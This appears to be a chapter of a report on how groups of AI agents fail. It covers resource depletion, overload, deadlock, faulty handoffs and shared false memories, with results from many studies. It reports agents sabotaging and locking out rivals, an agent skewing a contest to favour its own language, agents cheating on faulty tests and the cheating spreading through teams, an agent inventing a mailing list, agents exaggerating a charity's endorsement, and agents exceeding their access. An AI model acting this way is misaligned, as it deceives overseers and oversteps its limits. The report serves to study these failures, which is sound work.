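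An operator can easily mistake a service that supplies software for a tool that each agent uses separately. Step 3 avoids this mistake if the operator records what the agents' permissions allow them to read and change, whatever the service is for. Simon also describes an earlier case, starting in May, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access made about 17,000 edits to a little-used programming wiki. A map that listed their access as read-only would have been wrong. To test such entries, an operator can leave a harmless mark from one account with the agents' permissions and check whether a second such account can see it.

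Removing messages from a shared service does not remove the link between the agents that use it. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the original message board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again. The map should therefore list the service itself and keep showing the link until the service isolates its users from one another.

Other links appear only after launch. An agent may connect to a new tool or start further agents, so the map needs a date and someone who updates it. Records of live activity can later reveal missing links. Reid and colleagues add that a system built to deal with people may end up dealing with those people's agents. If a customer uses an assistant to answer the claims office's letters, the office has a fifth agent to add to its map, owned by someone outside the office.

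## How agents overuse or block a shared resource

A map of a planned system lists what the agents share and how much of it there is. If the agents want more than that, the result depends on the resource. They can deplete a renewable stock until it stops recovering, or overload a service with limited capacity. If each agent needs two resources at once, agents can block one another by taking one each. Agents that answer each other's messages can keep using computing power after the exchange has stopped being useful. Researchers have produced all four failures in experiments, mostly with two to five agents, and the agents rarely had to break a rule.

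### Running down a resource that renews

Some resources grow back at a speed that depends on how much is left. A lake with few fish produces few young, and a full lake has no food for more. The usual model of this is logistic growth. If S is the current stock, K the most the lake can hold and r the growth rate of a very small stock, then in each round the stock grows by

rS(1 − S/K).

Growth is zero when the lake is empty or full. It peaks at rK/4, when the stock is half of K. No group can take more than rK/4 every round indefinitely.

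Suppose K is 100 and r is 0.4, so growth peaks at 10 units a round. Four agents share a stock that starts at 50, and each takes 3 units a round, the most its rules allow.

| Round | Stock at the start | Growth | Agents want | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 8 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 12 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 12 | 13.7 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 12 | 0 |

The stock loses only 2 units in the first round, but a smaller stock grows more slowly, so the losses get larger. In round 14, fewer than 9 units remain, but the agents try to take 12. An empty stock doesn't grow, so it stays empty even if the agents stop taking from it.

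If each agent had taken 2.5 units from the start, the stock would have stayed at 50. If they cut back to 2.5 only after seven rounds, growth is down to 9 units, so their combined take of 10 still shrinks the stock. Each agent would have to take less than about 2.25 for the stock to recover. An operator therefore can't protect such a stock by checking once that the agents' limits add up to a safe total, because the safe total falls as the stock shrinks.

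The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that communities can sustain a shared resource through monitoring and penalties for overuse that increase in steps. But in GovSim, a simulation from 2024, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked at what point such a failure begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

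In the simulation, four copies of one model each ran a small electricity producer with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using its own surplus, each agent still needed 2.75 kWh a night, or 11 kWh in total for the four. They could draw this from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh, started at 30 kWh and regrew logistically. An agent could also switch off some of its demand, add energy to the reserve, or fall back on the public grid.

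Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity service going. The instructions included a note that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve that capacity or cooperate. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected renewal but not one another's withdrawals, and they could not communicate.

The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only the growth rate. They ran each of three models ten times under each condition, with 24 rounds per run. The table gives the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve grows fastest, as a share of that level.

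| Peak renewal per round | Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The abundant condition in the top row is a control. It shows that the instructions alone did not lead the agents to drain the reserve. When demand was 10% above peak renewal, each model's smallest shortfall was larger than its largest shortfall when demand equaled peak renewal.

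When demand was 20% above peak renewal, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. The GPT agents requested only 4% more than peak renewal over the first 12 rounds and still ended with an empty reserve, for the same reason as in the illustration. The agents had to take energy from the grid mainly in the second half of the run, which accounted for between 93% and 99% of the total.

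To find out whether this was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues searched for one policy that would give the group the best service over time if all four agents followed it. That policy kept the reserve at or above the level at which it renews fastest in every condition. It required only a modest sacrifice. With demand at 11 kWh and peak renewal at 9.17 kWh, the agents together had to give up roughly 1.8 kWh a night, or a little under half a kWh each, out of a total night-time demand of 10 kWh.

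Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers also calculated what agents would do if each cared only about its own service. When these agents valued each round 95% as much as the one before, they too preserved the reserve. At 90%, they drained it about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, but the researchers note that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

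With demand 20% above peak renewal, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't reduce GPT's or Grok's. Faster renewal didn't help when demand rose in proportion, with shortfalls between 63% and 72%.

The damage within a run was limited. At the highest scarcity, the agents took an average of 17 to 40 kWh from the grid, or 6% to 15% of the 264 kWh they needed beyond their own supply over 24 rounds. The damage would presumably be greater in a longer run, since an empty reserve recovers only if the agents put energy back.

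Most digital quotas, unlike this reserve, refill in full regardless of past use. The claims office's 2,000 calls come back at midnight however many the agents used the day before, so heavy use can exhaust one day's budget without causing a lasting collapse. The logistic model fits better where heavy use damages the source itself, as with a battery that wears out. It may also partly fit reviewers' time, if overworked reviewers leave and the others then have more work.

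### Overloading a fixed capacity

Many services that agents use can do only a fixed amount of work per minute. Heavy use can waste some of that capacity, even if it does not reduce the capacity available later.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent handled one kind of work, such as images or code, and did it better with more power. In every round, each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)².

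The server can exactly meet five requests of 4 units. If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the total is 24 and the server multiplies each request by 0.69. That agent gets 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each, so it gains by asking for more, although the server now delivers under 17 units instead of 20. An agent gets the most in that round by asking for 8, whatever the others request. If all five do so, each receives 2 units, half of what each would get if all asked for 4.

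Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the agents' instructions. One put the agent's own output first and avoiding overload second, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. Overload was milder under the second and third versions, but no version prevented it, even though the agents received a report on the server's cuts after each round. Some agents kept their requests high while others lowered theirs.

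The experiment was small, with three repetitions of five rounds, and its rule was harsh. If the server had divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests, five requests of 8 would have received 4 each and no capacity would have been wasted. But a real service can also lose useful output under overload, and one common reason is that clients resend rejected requests.

In the running example, ten agents make 1,000 calls a minute to a database that can handle 600, so it rejects 400. Suppose the agents' software sends the rejected calls again a minute later, on top of 1,000 new ones. The database receives 1,400 calls in the second minute and rejects 800. In the third minute it receives 1,800. Traffic keeps growing by 400 calls a minute, although new work arrives at the same rate. By the tenth minute the database receives 4,600 calls and handles only 13% of them.

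The overload also continues after demand falls. If new demand drops to 500 calls a minute after ten minutes, 4,000 rejected calls are still waiting. The database can clear only 100 of them a minute while handling the new calls, so it needs another 40 minutes to catch up.

Whether this happens depends on what the limits count. If an agent's 100 calls a minute include repeats, traffic stays at 1,000 and the unfinished work piles up with the agents. But if the software between the agents and the database repeats calls automatically, traffic can grow while every agent stays within its limit. The calculation also assumes that rejecting a call takes the database no work. If it takes a tenth of the work of answering one, rejecting 6,000 calls a minute would use all of the database's capacity.

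In one run of the job queue that Anthropic tested, agents made 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. One of the agents' background programs sent 108,000 requests an hour. If a free place goes to whoever asks next, each agent has a reason to ask more often than the others. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the queue could have accepted, so the figures show how much traffic the agents wasted but not how much work they lost. In a real system, an operator's limits might have stopped the programs sooner.

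Agents can overload a service without retries if they misjudge how much the others will use. In the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) adapted the problem for groups of three or four agents and a system that could supply one or two units a round. Every agent chose whether to request a unit in each of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents had information about the group size, the capacity and recent demand but could not communicate.

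The baseline was agents that choose at random, at a rate that makes average demand equal to capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent tosses a coin, and the system is overloaded in 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs for the two sizes also differed in other ways, so size may not explain the gap. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are long out of date.

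How often agents overloaded the system depended heavily on a line in their instructions describing their personality. With three agents and one unit of the shared resource, agents described as cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as random choice at the matching rate. Contrarian agents did so in 70% of rounds, agents that expected trends to continue in 81%, and optimistic agents in 89%.

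Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, which leads agents to make the same choices at the same time. That may be part of it, but their measure of how independently the agents behaved was close to its maximum in these four sets of runs. High demand alone would be enough to cause the overloads. If three agents each independently request a unit in 80% of rounds, they overload the system about 90% of the time. The scoring also gave little reward for restraint, since an agent that stayed away lost a point whenever the system was not overloaded, even if the others had used all the capacity.

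Agents could also be too cautious. About a quarter of the 154 agents across all runs made few requests, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them received nothing in 100 rounds. In a real system, each of those three would be a component that never runs, and an alarm set only for overload would not detect it.

Agents can also use moves that the rules permit to shut another agent out. Huang and colleagues had three agents queue for one processor. Each had a ten-hour job, and there were 20 cheap hours between them. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials the first agent used this move, always to help the third in line. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to share all the cheap hours and the second never finished.

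The researchers treat this as a failure, and it was unfair to the second agent. But the alliance completed two jobs, while plain queueing under the experiment's prices and budgets would have let all three agents finish the first stage and none finish the second. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the operator cares more about total output or about every agent getting a turn.

### Deadlock

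Agents can block one another even when there are enough resources for all of them. In the claims office, only one agent at a time can edit a record. Suppose the assessment agent has opened a claim and needs the customer's record to finish, while the letters agent has opened the customer's record and needs the claim. Each keeps its record open while it waits for the other. Engineers call this a circular wait, and it can involve any number of agents. Each agent's log shows only that it is waiting.

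The standard example is the Dining Philosophers, a problem that goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five agents on this problem, all running the same model. In each turn, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. After an agent ate, both its forks became free again. The agents could not communicate. Each model had 20 or 30 runs of up to 30 turns each. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock.

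| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, those that chose at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although with so few runs the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance. But the random agents also ate less, at 0.30 meals a turn between them, compared with about 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

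When agents take turns, they can't all grab a resource at the same time, and this ended the deadlocks for most of the models. Claude and Grok still failed because they waited too much. In Claude's failed runs, about 36% of all actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and Claude's runs reached the 30-turn limit. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count this as deadlock too.

The figures may overstate how long agents would stay stuck. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could put its fork down on the next turn. The figures are therefore better evidence of how often agents get into a circular wait than of how often they fail to get out of one.

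One of the two classical cures is a fixed order. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and everyone must pick up the lower-numbered fork first. In a circular wait, every agent would then be waiting for a fork with a higher number than the one it holds. The numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible. In the claims office, the rule could be to open the customer's record before the claim. The letters agent and the assessment agent would then compete for the customer's record, and whichever got it could go on to open the claim.

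The other solution is to break the symmetry between the agents. If four philosophers start with the left fork and one starts with the right, they cannot all hold a left fork at the same time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested two ways to prevent deadlock on Gemini 2.5 Flash, each by adding a paragraph to the model's instructions. The first set a fixed order, in which agents with even seat numbers took the right fork first and those with odd numbers took the left. The second broke the symmetry between agents by having them sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork. Each method reduced the deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

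The seat rule makes a full circular wait impossible as long as every agent follows it, whereas varied waiting only makes one less likely. Agents also ate more under the seat rule, at 0.73 meals a turn against 0.28 with varied waiting, but they shared the meals less equally. An operator who adopts a fixed order should therefore also check that no agent is always last.

### Exchanges with no end point

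An agent that follows an open-ended instruction may have no reason to stop. A single agent can waste resources this way, and two agents can also give each other new work. *Agents of Chaos* is the best account of this. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents for two weeks in February 2026 with their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

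One loop appeared during set-up, before anyone had tried to cause one. An owner asked an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering messages it had already answered, because the instruction didn't define when a message was finished. The owner eventually fixed this by restricting replies to unread email.

Later a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to produce a loop on purpose:

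- The researcher asked an agent named Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped, which was reasonable.
- The next task was to record the time of each check in the same file that Ash was monitoring. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete.
- Ash then contacted another agent, Flux, to compare projects. Flux misread its own messages as coming from a second copy of itself. It ended the exchange after about six minutes.
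- Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for about an hour, designed a procedure for coordinating agents along the way, and then stopped.

The conversations ended without human help, but the background programs remained. Ash's two programs had no end condition, and during the last exchange Flux had scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. An operator who looked only at the chat would have concluded that the activity was over.

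These agents may not have been compliant, since they used their owner's computing power for someone else. The set-up also went against security advice for OpenClaw, the software they ran on, which was not meant for several users. The email loop is a clearer example of a compliant agent because the agent followed its owner's instruction.

The same study gives an example of storage filling up. Two agents agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the email server stopped working properly. The attack was deliberate, but ordinary users could make the memory files grow just by talking to the agents, though this would use up storage more slowly.

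A reply rule that is harmless with two agents can overload a shared channel with three. If each agent answers every message from the others, two agents produce only one new message at a time. With three, each message draws two replies, so the number of new messages doubles every round, and one opening message would lead to 1,024 replies in the tenth round. This is only an illustration, and the agents would probably hit a limit or stop sooner.

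### What instructions, communication and group size changed

An extra paragraph of instructions removed deadlock at the table, but telling agents to put the system first did not remove overload on the server. A likely reason is that the seat rule gives each agent a specific action it can take without information about the others, and following the rule also helps the agent eat. An agent on the server had to guess what the others would request, and got less if it held back alone. This suggests that an operator should turn a group goal into a specific action for each agent where possible, and otherwise rely on a scheduler or quota outside the agents.

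Instructing agents to think about the other agents can also reduce deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict its neighbours' actions before choosing its own, deadlock fell to 5%. It rose to 100% when the instructions stated the rules but no goal. They tested these variants on only one model.

Communication helped when the agents had time to revise their plans. One round of messages before each action left Gemini's deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 86.7%. Three rounds brought it to zero, and five rounds to 5%, or one run in 20. If the agents all announce the same plan at once, a single round reveals the conflict too late for them to change it. Even with three rounds, the agents carried out their stated plans only about 76% of the time, and the extra messages required four to five times as many calls to the model. Giving the agents a record of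 recent turns instead had no clear effect.

The job queue gave agents no channel for reaching such an agreement. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents settle on common practices, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on the model. A channel can also carry the endless exchanges described above, and sellers can use it to coordinate prices.

The evidence on group size is mixed. With ten agents at the table instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, and Llama's fell from 76.7% to 16.7%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a full circle of waiting agents is less likely to form by chance in a larger group. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because if deadlock depended only on every agent independently making the same first grab, a 90% rate for five agents would imply about 81% for ten. The agents may also have responded to the number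 itself, which appeared in their instructions. Results from only two group sizes are weak support for adding agents to prevent deadlock.

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game in shared code for 12 hours, and larger groups got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the final code. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 completed a high share of its changes while its agents worked on the same files. Instructions that assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference. Newer models can clearly do better, so failure rates from older ones should not be treated as fixed.

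Most of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, including the energy reserve group, the philosophers, and Ash and Flux. Mori and Johnson used models from three developers, but they compared them by size and personality and did not test uniform groups against mixed ones. Identical copies suit an operator who runs one model throughout, and they ensure that a model that drains a reserve also faces the resulting shortage.

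Mixed groups could behave quite differently. Agents with different habits might be less likely to reach for the same fork, but a model that saves energy could lose out to one that doesn't. In the first half of the runs at the highest scarcity, Gemini agents requested 48% more than peak renewal and GPT agents 4% more. These results don't show how a group of two Gemini and two GPT agents would behave, because either model might change its requests as the other drew the reserve down.

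## How errors and conflicts pass between agents that depend on each other

Agents with enough computing power and storage can still fail together when one relies on another's work. An agent's rules mostly govern what it may do and rarely ensure that the information it acts on is accurate and current. An agent can therefore take a permitted action based on bad information and pass the error on to agents that rely on it.

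In the claims office, suppose the fraud agent marks a claim "clear" at 10:00 and the assessment agent reads the mark at 10:02. At 10:05 a second invoice for the same repair arrives, and the fraud agent changes the mark to "suspicious". The assessment agent, still relying on the "clear" mark, approves the payment at 10:10, and a minute later the letters agent tells the customer that the money is coming. All three agents have followed their rules. The letters agent has no reason to doubt the payment, because it sees the approval but not the mark it was based on.

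Later agents often miss such faults. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a group in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### What goes missing in a handoff

A handoff occurs when one agent passes work to another. In the simplest fault, the first agent leaves something out and the next agent fills it in, as the booking agent did with the trip to Sydney. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes the same behaviour in 900 records of agents at work, where models replaced missing items with plausible alternatives. An agent working alone can reread the original request, but an agent that receives a handoff may not have access to it.

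*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a coordinating agent gave programming work to a second agent, which saw only what the coordinator wrote in each call. The program was supposed to review a contract supplied in a field called "file_data", but the coordinator's paraphrase left out that name. The second agent guessed names such as "content" and "data", so the finished program never read the contract. None of the tested models had trouble reading attachments when they did the whole job themselves and read the task's own file.

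In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the best-known figures on how often failures arise between agents. They worked with expert annotators to identify 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 records, then used a language model to classify failures in a larger set. Across 1,642 records from seven popular systems, 32.3% of failures arose between agents, and the rest came from the system's design or poor checking of results. In one case, an agent had the required username format but didn't send it to the agent in charge, which didn't request it, and the login attempts kept failing.

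The figure of about a third is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often a group of agents fails. It also covers more than handoffs, because drifting off the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning both count as failures between agents, although a single agent can do either. The models were also older.

### How far forms help

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their booking example, the booking agent receives a form with the departure airport and class of travel left blank, so it stops and asks for them. Ordinary software can also reject an incomplete form, regardless of how either agent interprets it. But somebody has to answer the booking agent's question, or the agents may get stuck, much as in a deadlock.

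A standard form for messages between agents protects only the information its designer thought to include. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in simulated office work. In one workflow, an agent passed a person's request for information to a specialist agent, which held some details that the person was not allowed to see. The specialist could have checked the person's permissions but never did in 90 runs. It disclosed restricted details 73 times, and the agent in between passed on 70 of them. When the researchers attached the person's permissions to the request, there were no disclosures in 20 further runs on one model, and every request still got an answer.

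Agents have more trouble passing on meaning accurately than passing on a permission. In another workflow, a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. One agent summarises the meeting, others update the customer record and the sales forecast, and eventually an email goes to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

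This error most often started in a form. On the first pass, the decision was wrong in 28.7% of customer records, compared with 2.1% of free-text summaries, probably because a short status field has no room for "one manager is in favour and the committee hasn't decided". Later steps caught 60 of the 96 errors that appeared along the way. After a targeted repair, 3 of 20 new runs still failed.

Restrictions can also weaken as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested a fixed instruction to stop as it moved between agents. The stop held in all 120 cases when the next agent received the original state directly, but in only 65.8% when the handoff put a plan or deadline ahead of it. It held in 72.2% when the handoff kept the form's fields but shortened the text, so a handoff can keep a field and still weaken its wording.

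The purpose of each field therefore matters. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tests a form with separate fields for facts, for markers that limit how others may use them, and for local context. The form in *Handoff Debt* (2026), for coding agents, separates the software's own record from the previous agent's account. The record shows which files changed, which test ran last, and that the test failed. The account gives the agent's understanding of the problem and what it is unsure about. The next agent can then rely on the test result without accepting the previous agent's explanation.

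### The contact list that never existed

A shared record can pass a fault to every agent that reads it, while a handoff passes it to one agent at a time. The AI Village, a long-running public experiment, provides a clear example. In spring 2025, its four agents had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. Each had its own computer and memory, and they talked in a group chat.

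According to the organisers' account, AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an agent called o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. The file seemed to confirm that the list existed, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents, even though people told them repeatedly that there had never been a list. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

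The agents ran for only two hours a day, so the search took up to eight hours of each agent's time. The false belief may have lasted longer. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model wrote and may contain mistakes, first mentions the list on day 63 of the Village. On day 73 an organiser told the agents that the lost sign-ups they remembered were not real, and that one agent had probably made them up before all the agents recorded them in memory.

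The agents' memory system made this kind of mistake hard to undo. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent in the Village takes 40 actions and then decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it, and the summary tends to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them. A person correcting the mistake then has to overcome several memory files that all repeat it. In another incident, agents searched for a document that didn't exist and, when people told them so, interpreted the correction as gaslighting. They took the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document existed.

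More recent models have done something similar. While promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, the agents received polite rejections from the charity Heifer International. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly read the rejection it received, but it went along with the claim. Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign, agents were telling people Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

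The Village is an open-ended experiment with no control group, so we can't tell from it how common such episodes are. A simple precaution would be to make agents record the source of each entry in a shared memory and whether anyone had checked it. The contact list entry would then have read "o3 mentioned a list of 93 people; nobody has opened it", which is much harder to mistake for a fact.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

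Conventional software can interfere with itself in the same way. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia disrupted many services over about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to interference between separate automated processes, and no language-model agents were involved.

DynamoDB is a database service, and other systems find it through a list of network addresses that changes all the time. One program writes new plans for the list. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, work independently to put the plans into effect. The failure went as follows:

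1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It was, and the Enactor started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planning program produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
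4. The faster Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

The deletion removed every address for the service in that region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so people had to repair it by hand.

The problem then spread to systems that depended on the database. The system that manages physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Some healthy servers failed the test, and the system took them out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off part of this automatic response.

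AWS calls the original cause a latent defect. The defect was a gap between checking and writing, and it caused harm only when two Enactors worked at particular speeds, so testing one Enactor at a time would have missed it.

The standard way to close such a gap is to make the check part of the write. In the claims office, the database could give the fraud mark a version number and accept a payment only if that number still matches the one the assessment agent read. The payment at 10:10 would then fail because the mark changed at 10:05, and the agent would have to read the mark again. Language-model agents need this protection at least as much as the Enactors did, since they can spend minutes planning between reading a record and acting on it.

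### Agents that share code or have incompatible orders

Version control software already applies this kind of check to shared code. Each agent edits its own copy of the code and proposes the change. If somebody else has changed the same lines in the meantime, the software reports a conflict and does not combine the two versions. This makes outdated work less likely to overwrite newer work, but someone has to resolve the conflict or abandon the change.

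In Anthropic's game-building experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most such conflicts by sharing little code. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in the files it worked on.

Agents that work in separate files still depend on each other, because the parts of a game have to fit together. All the models' games were poor, with confusing interfaces and speeds that no person could play at. Anthropic attributes this largely to the models' poor taste, so the games provide little evidence about whether using separate files did any harm.

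Agents had an easier time when they didn't need each other's results. In a search for security flaws, one agent's missed flaw doesn't spoil another's work, whereas a broken file in a game can. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside the code the separate agents were told to search, and within that code the two methods did about equally well for the tokens they used.

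Incompatible orders are worse than conflicting edits, because no order of working satisfies them all. When Anthropic told three agents to move the same software into three different languages, every model it tested soon turned to sabotage. The models differed in how the conflict ended. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times per model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

- In a truce, all the agents agreed to a settlement, which could mean standing down.
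- In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out.
- In an ending by passivity, all but one agent refused to take part.
- Some runs never settled.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, with dozens of conflicts still open. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in.

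A truce is much better than an endless fight, but it isn't always what the operator wants. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped their assignments. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents settled the matter among themselves, even though someone had ordered the other two versions.

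### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that build on each other's work pick up each other's methods, including forbidden ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

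The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With a cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

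Vaid traced the rise from 7% to 33% to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Working with other agents had little to do with it. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An operator could find this part of the problem by testing one agent with the exact instructions used in the real system.

Separately, seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding the first one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, an older model. This may partly be because the record showed agents code that worked. But the label also mattered, because agents copied the same code far less often when it was marked as rejected or when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

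A compliance rate measured on an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a team behaves. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and act independently. On average about one of them cheats, and the chance that at least one does is 69%. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and all the others see it, about 14 of the remaining 15 would cheat in the next round at Vaid's rate of 94%. This is only an illustration, but it shows why an operator can't estimate how many agents in a team will cheat by multiplying the individual rate by the number of agents.

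Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. In smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

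The effect had limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. In another experiment, an earlier accepted cheat made little difference when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes (39% cheated, against 32%). Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. Because these agents broke a rule, this is a spread of violations, not a failure of compliant agents. It matters to operators because agents that passed as compliant on their own may stop complying once they can see each other's work.

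### Whether more capable models remove these failures

Several of these failures become less common as models improve. In *AppSci-Bench*, the strongest models, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the field name. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions using overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As it lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

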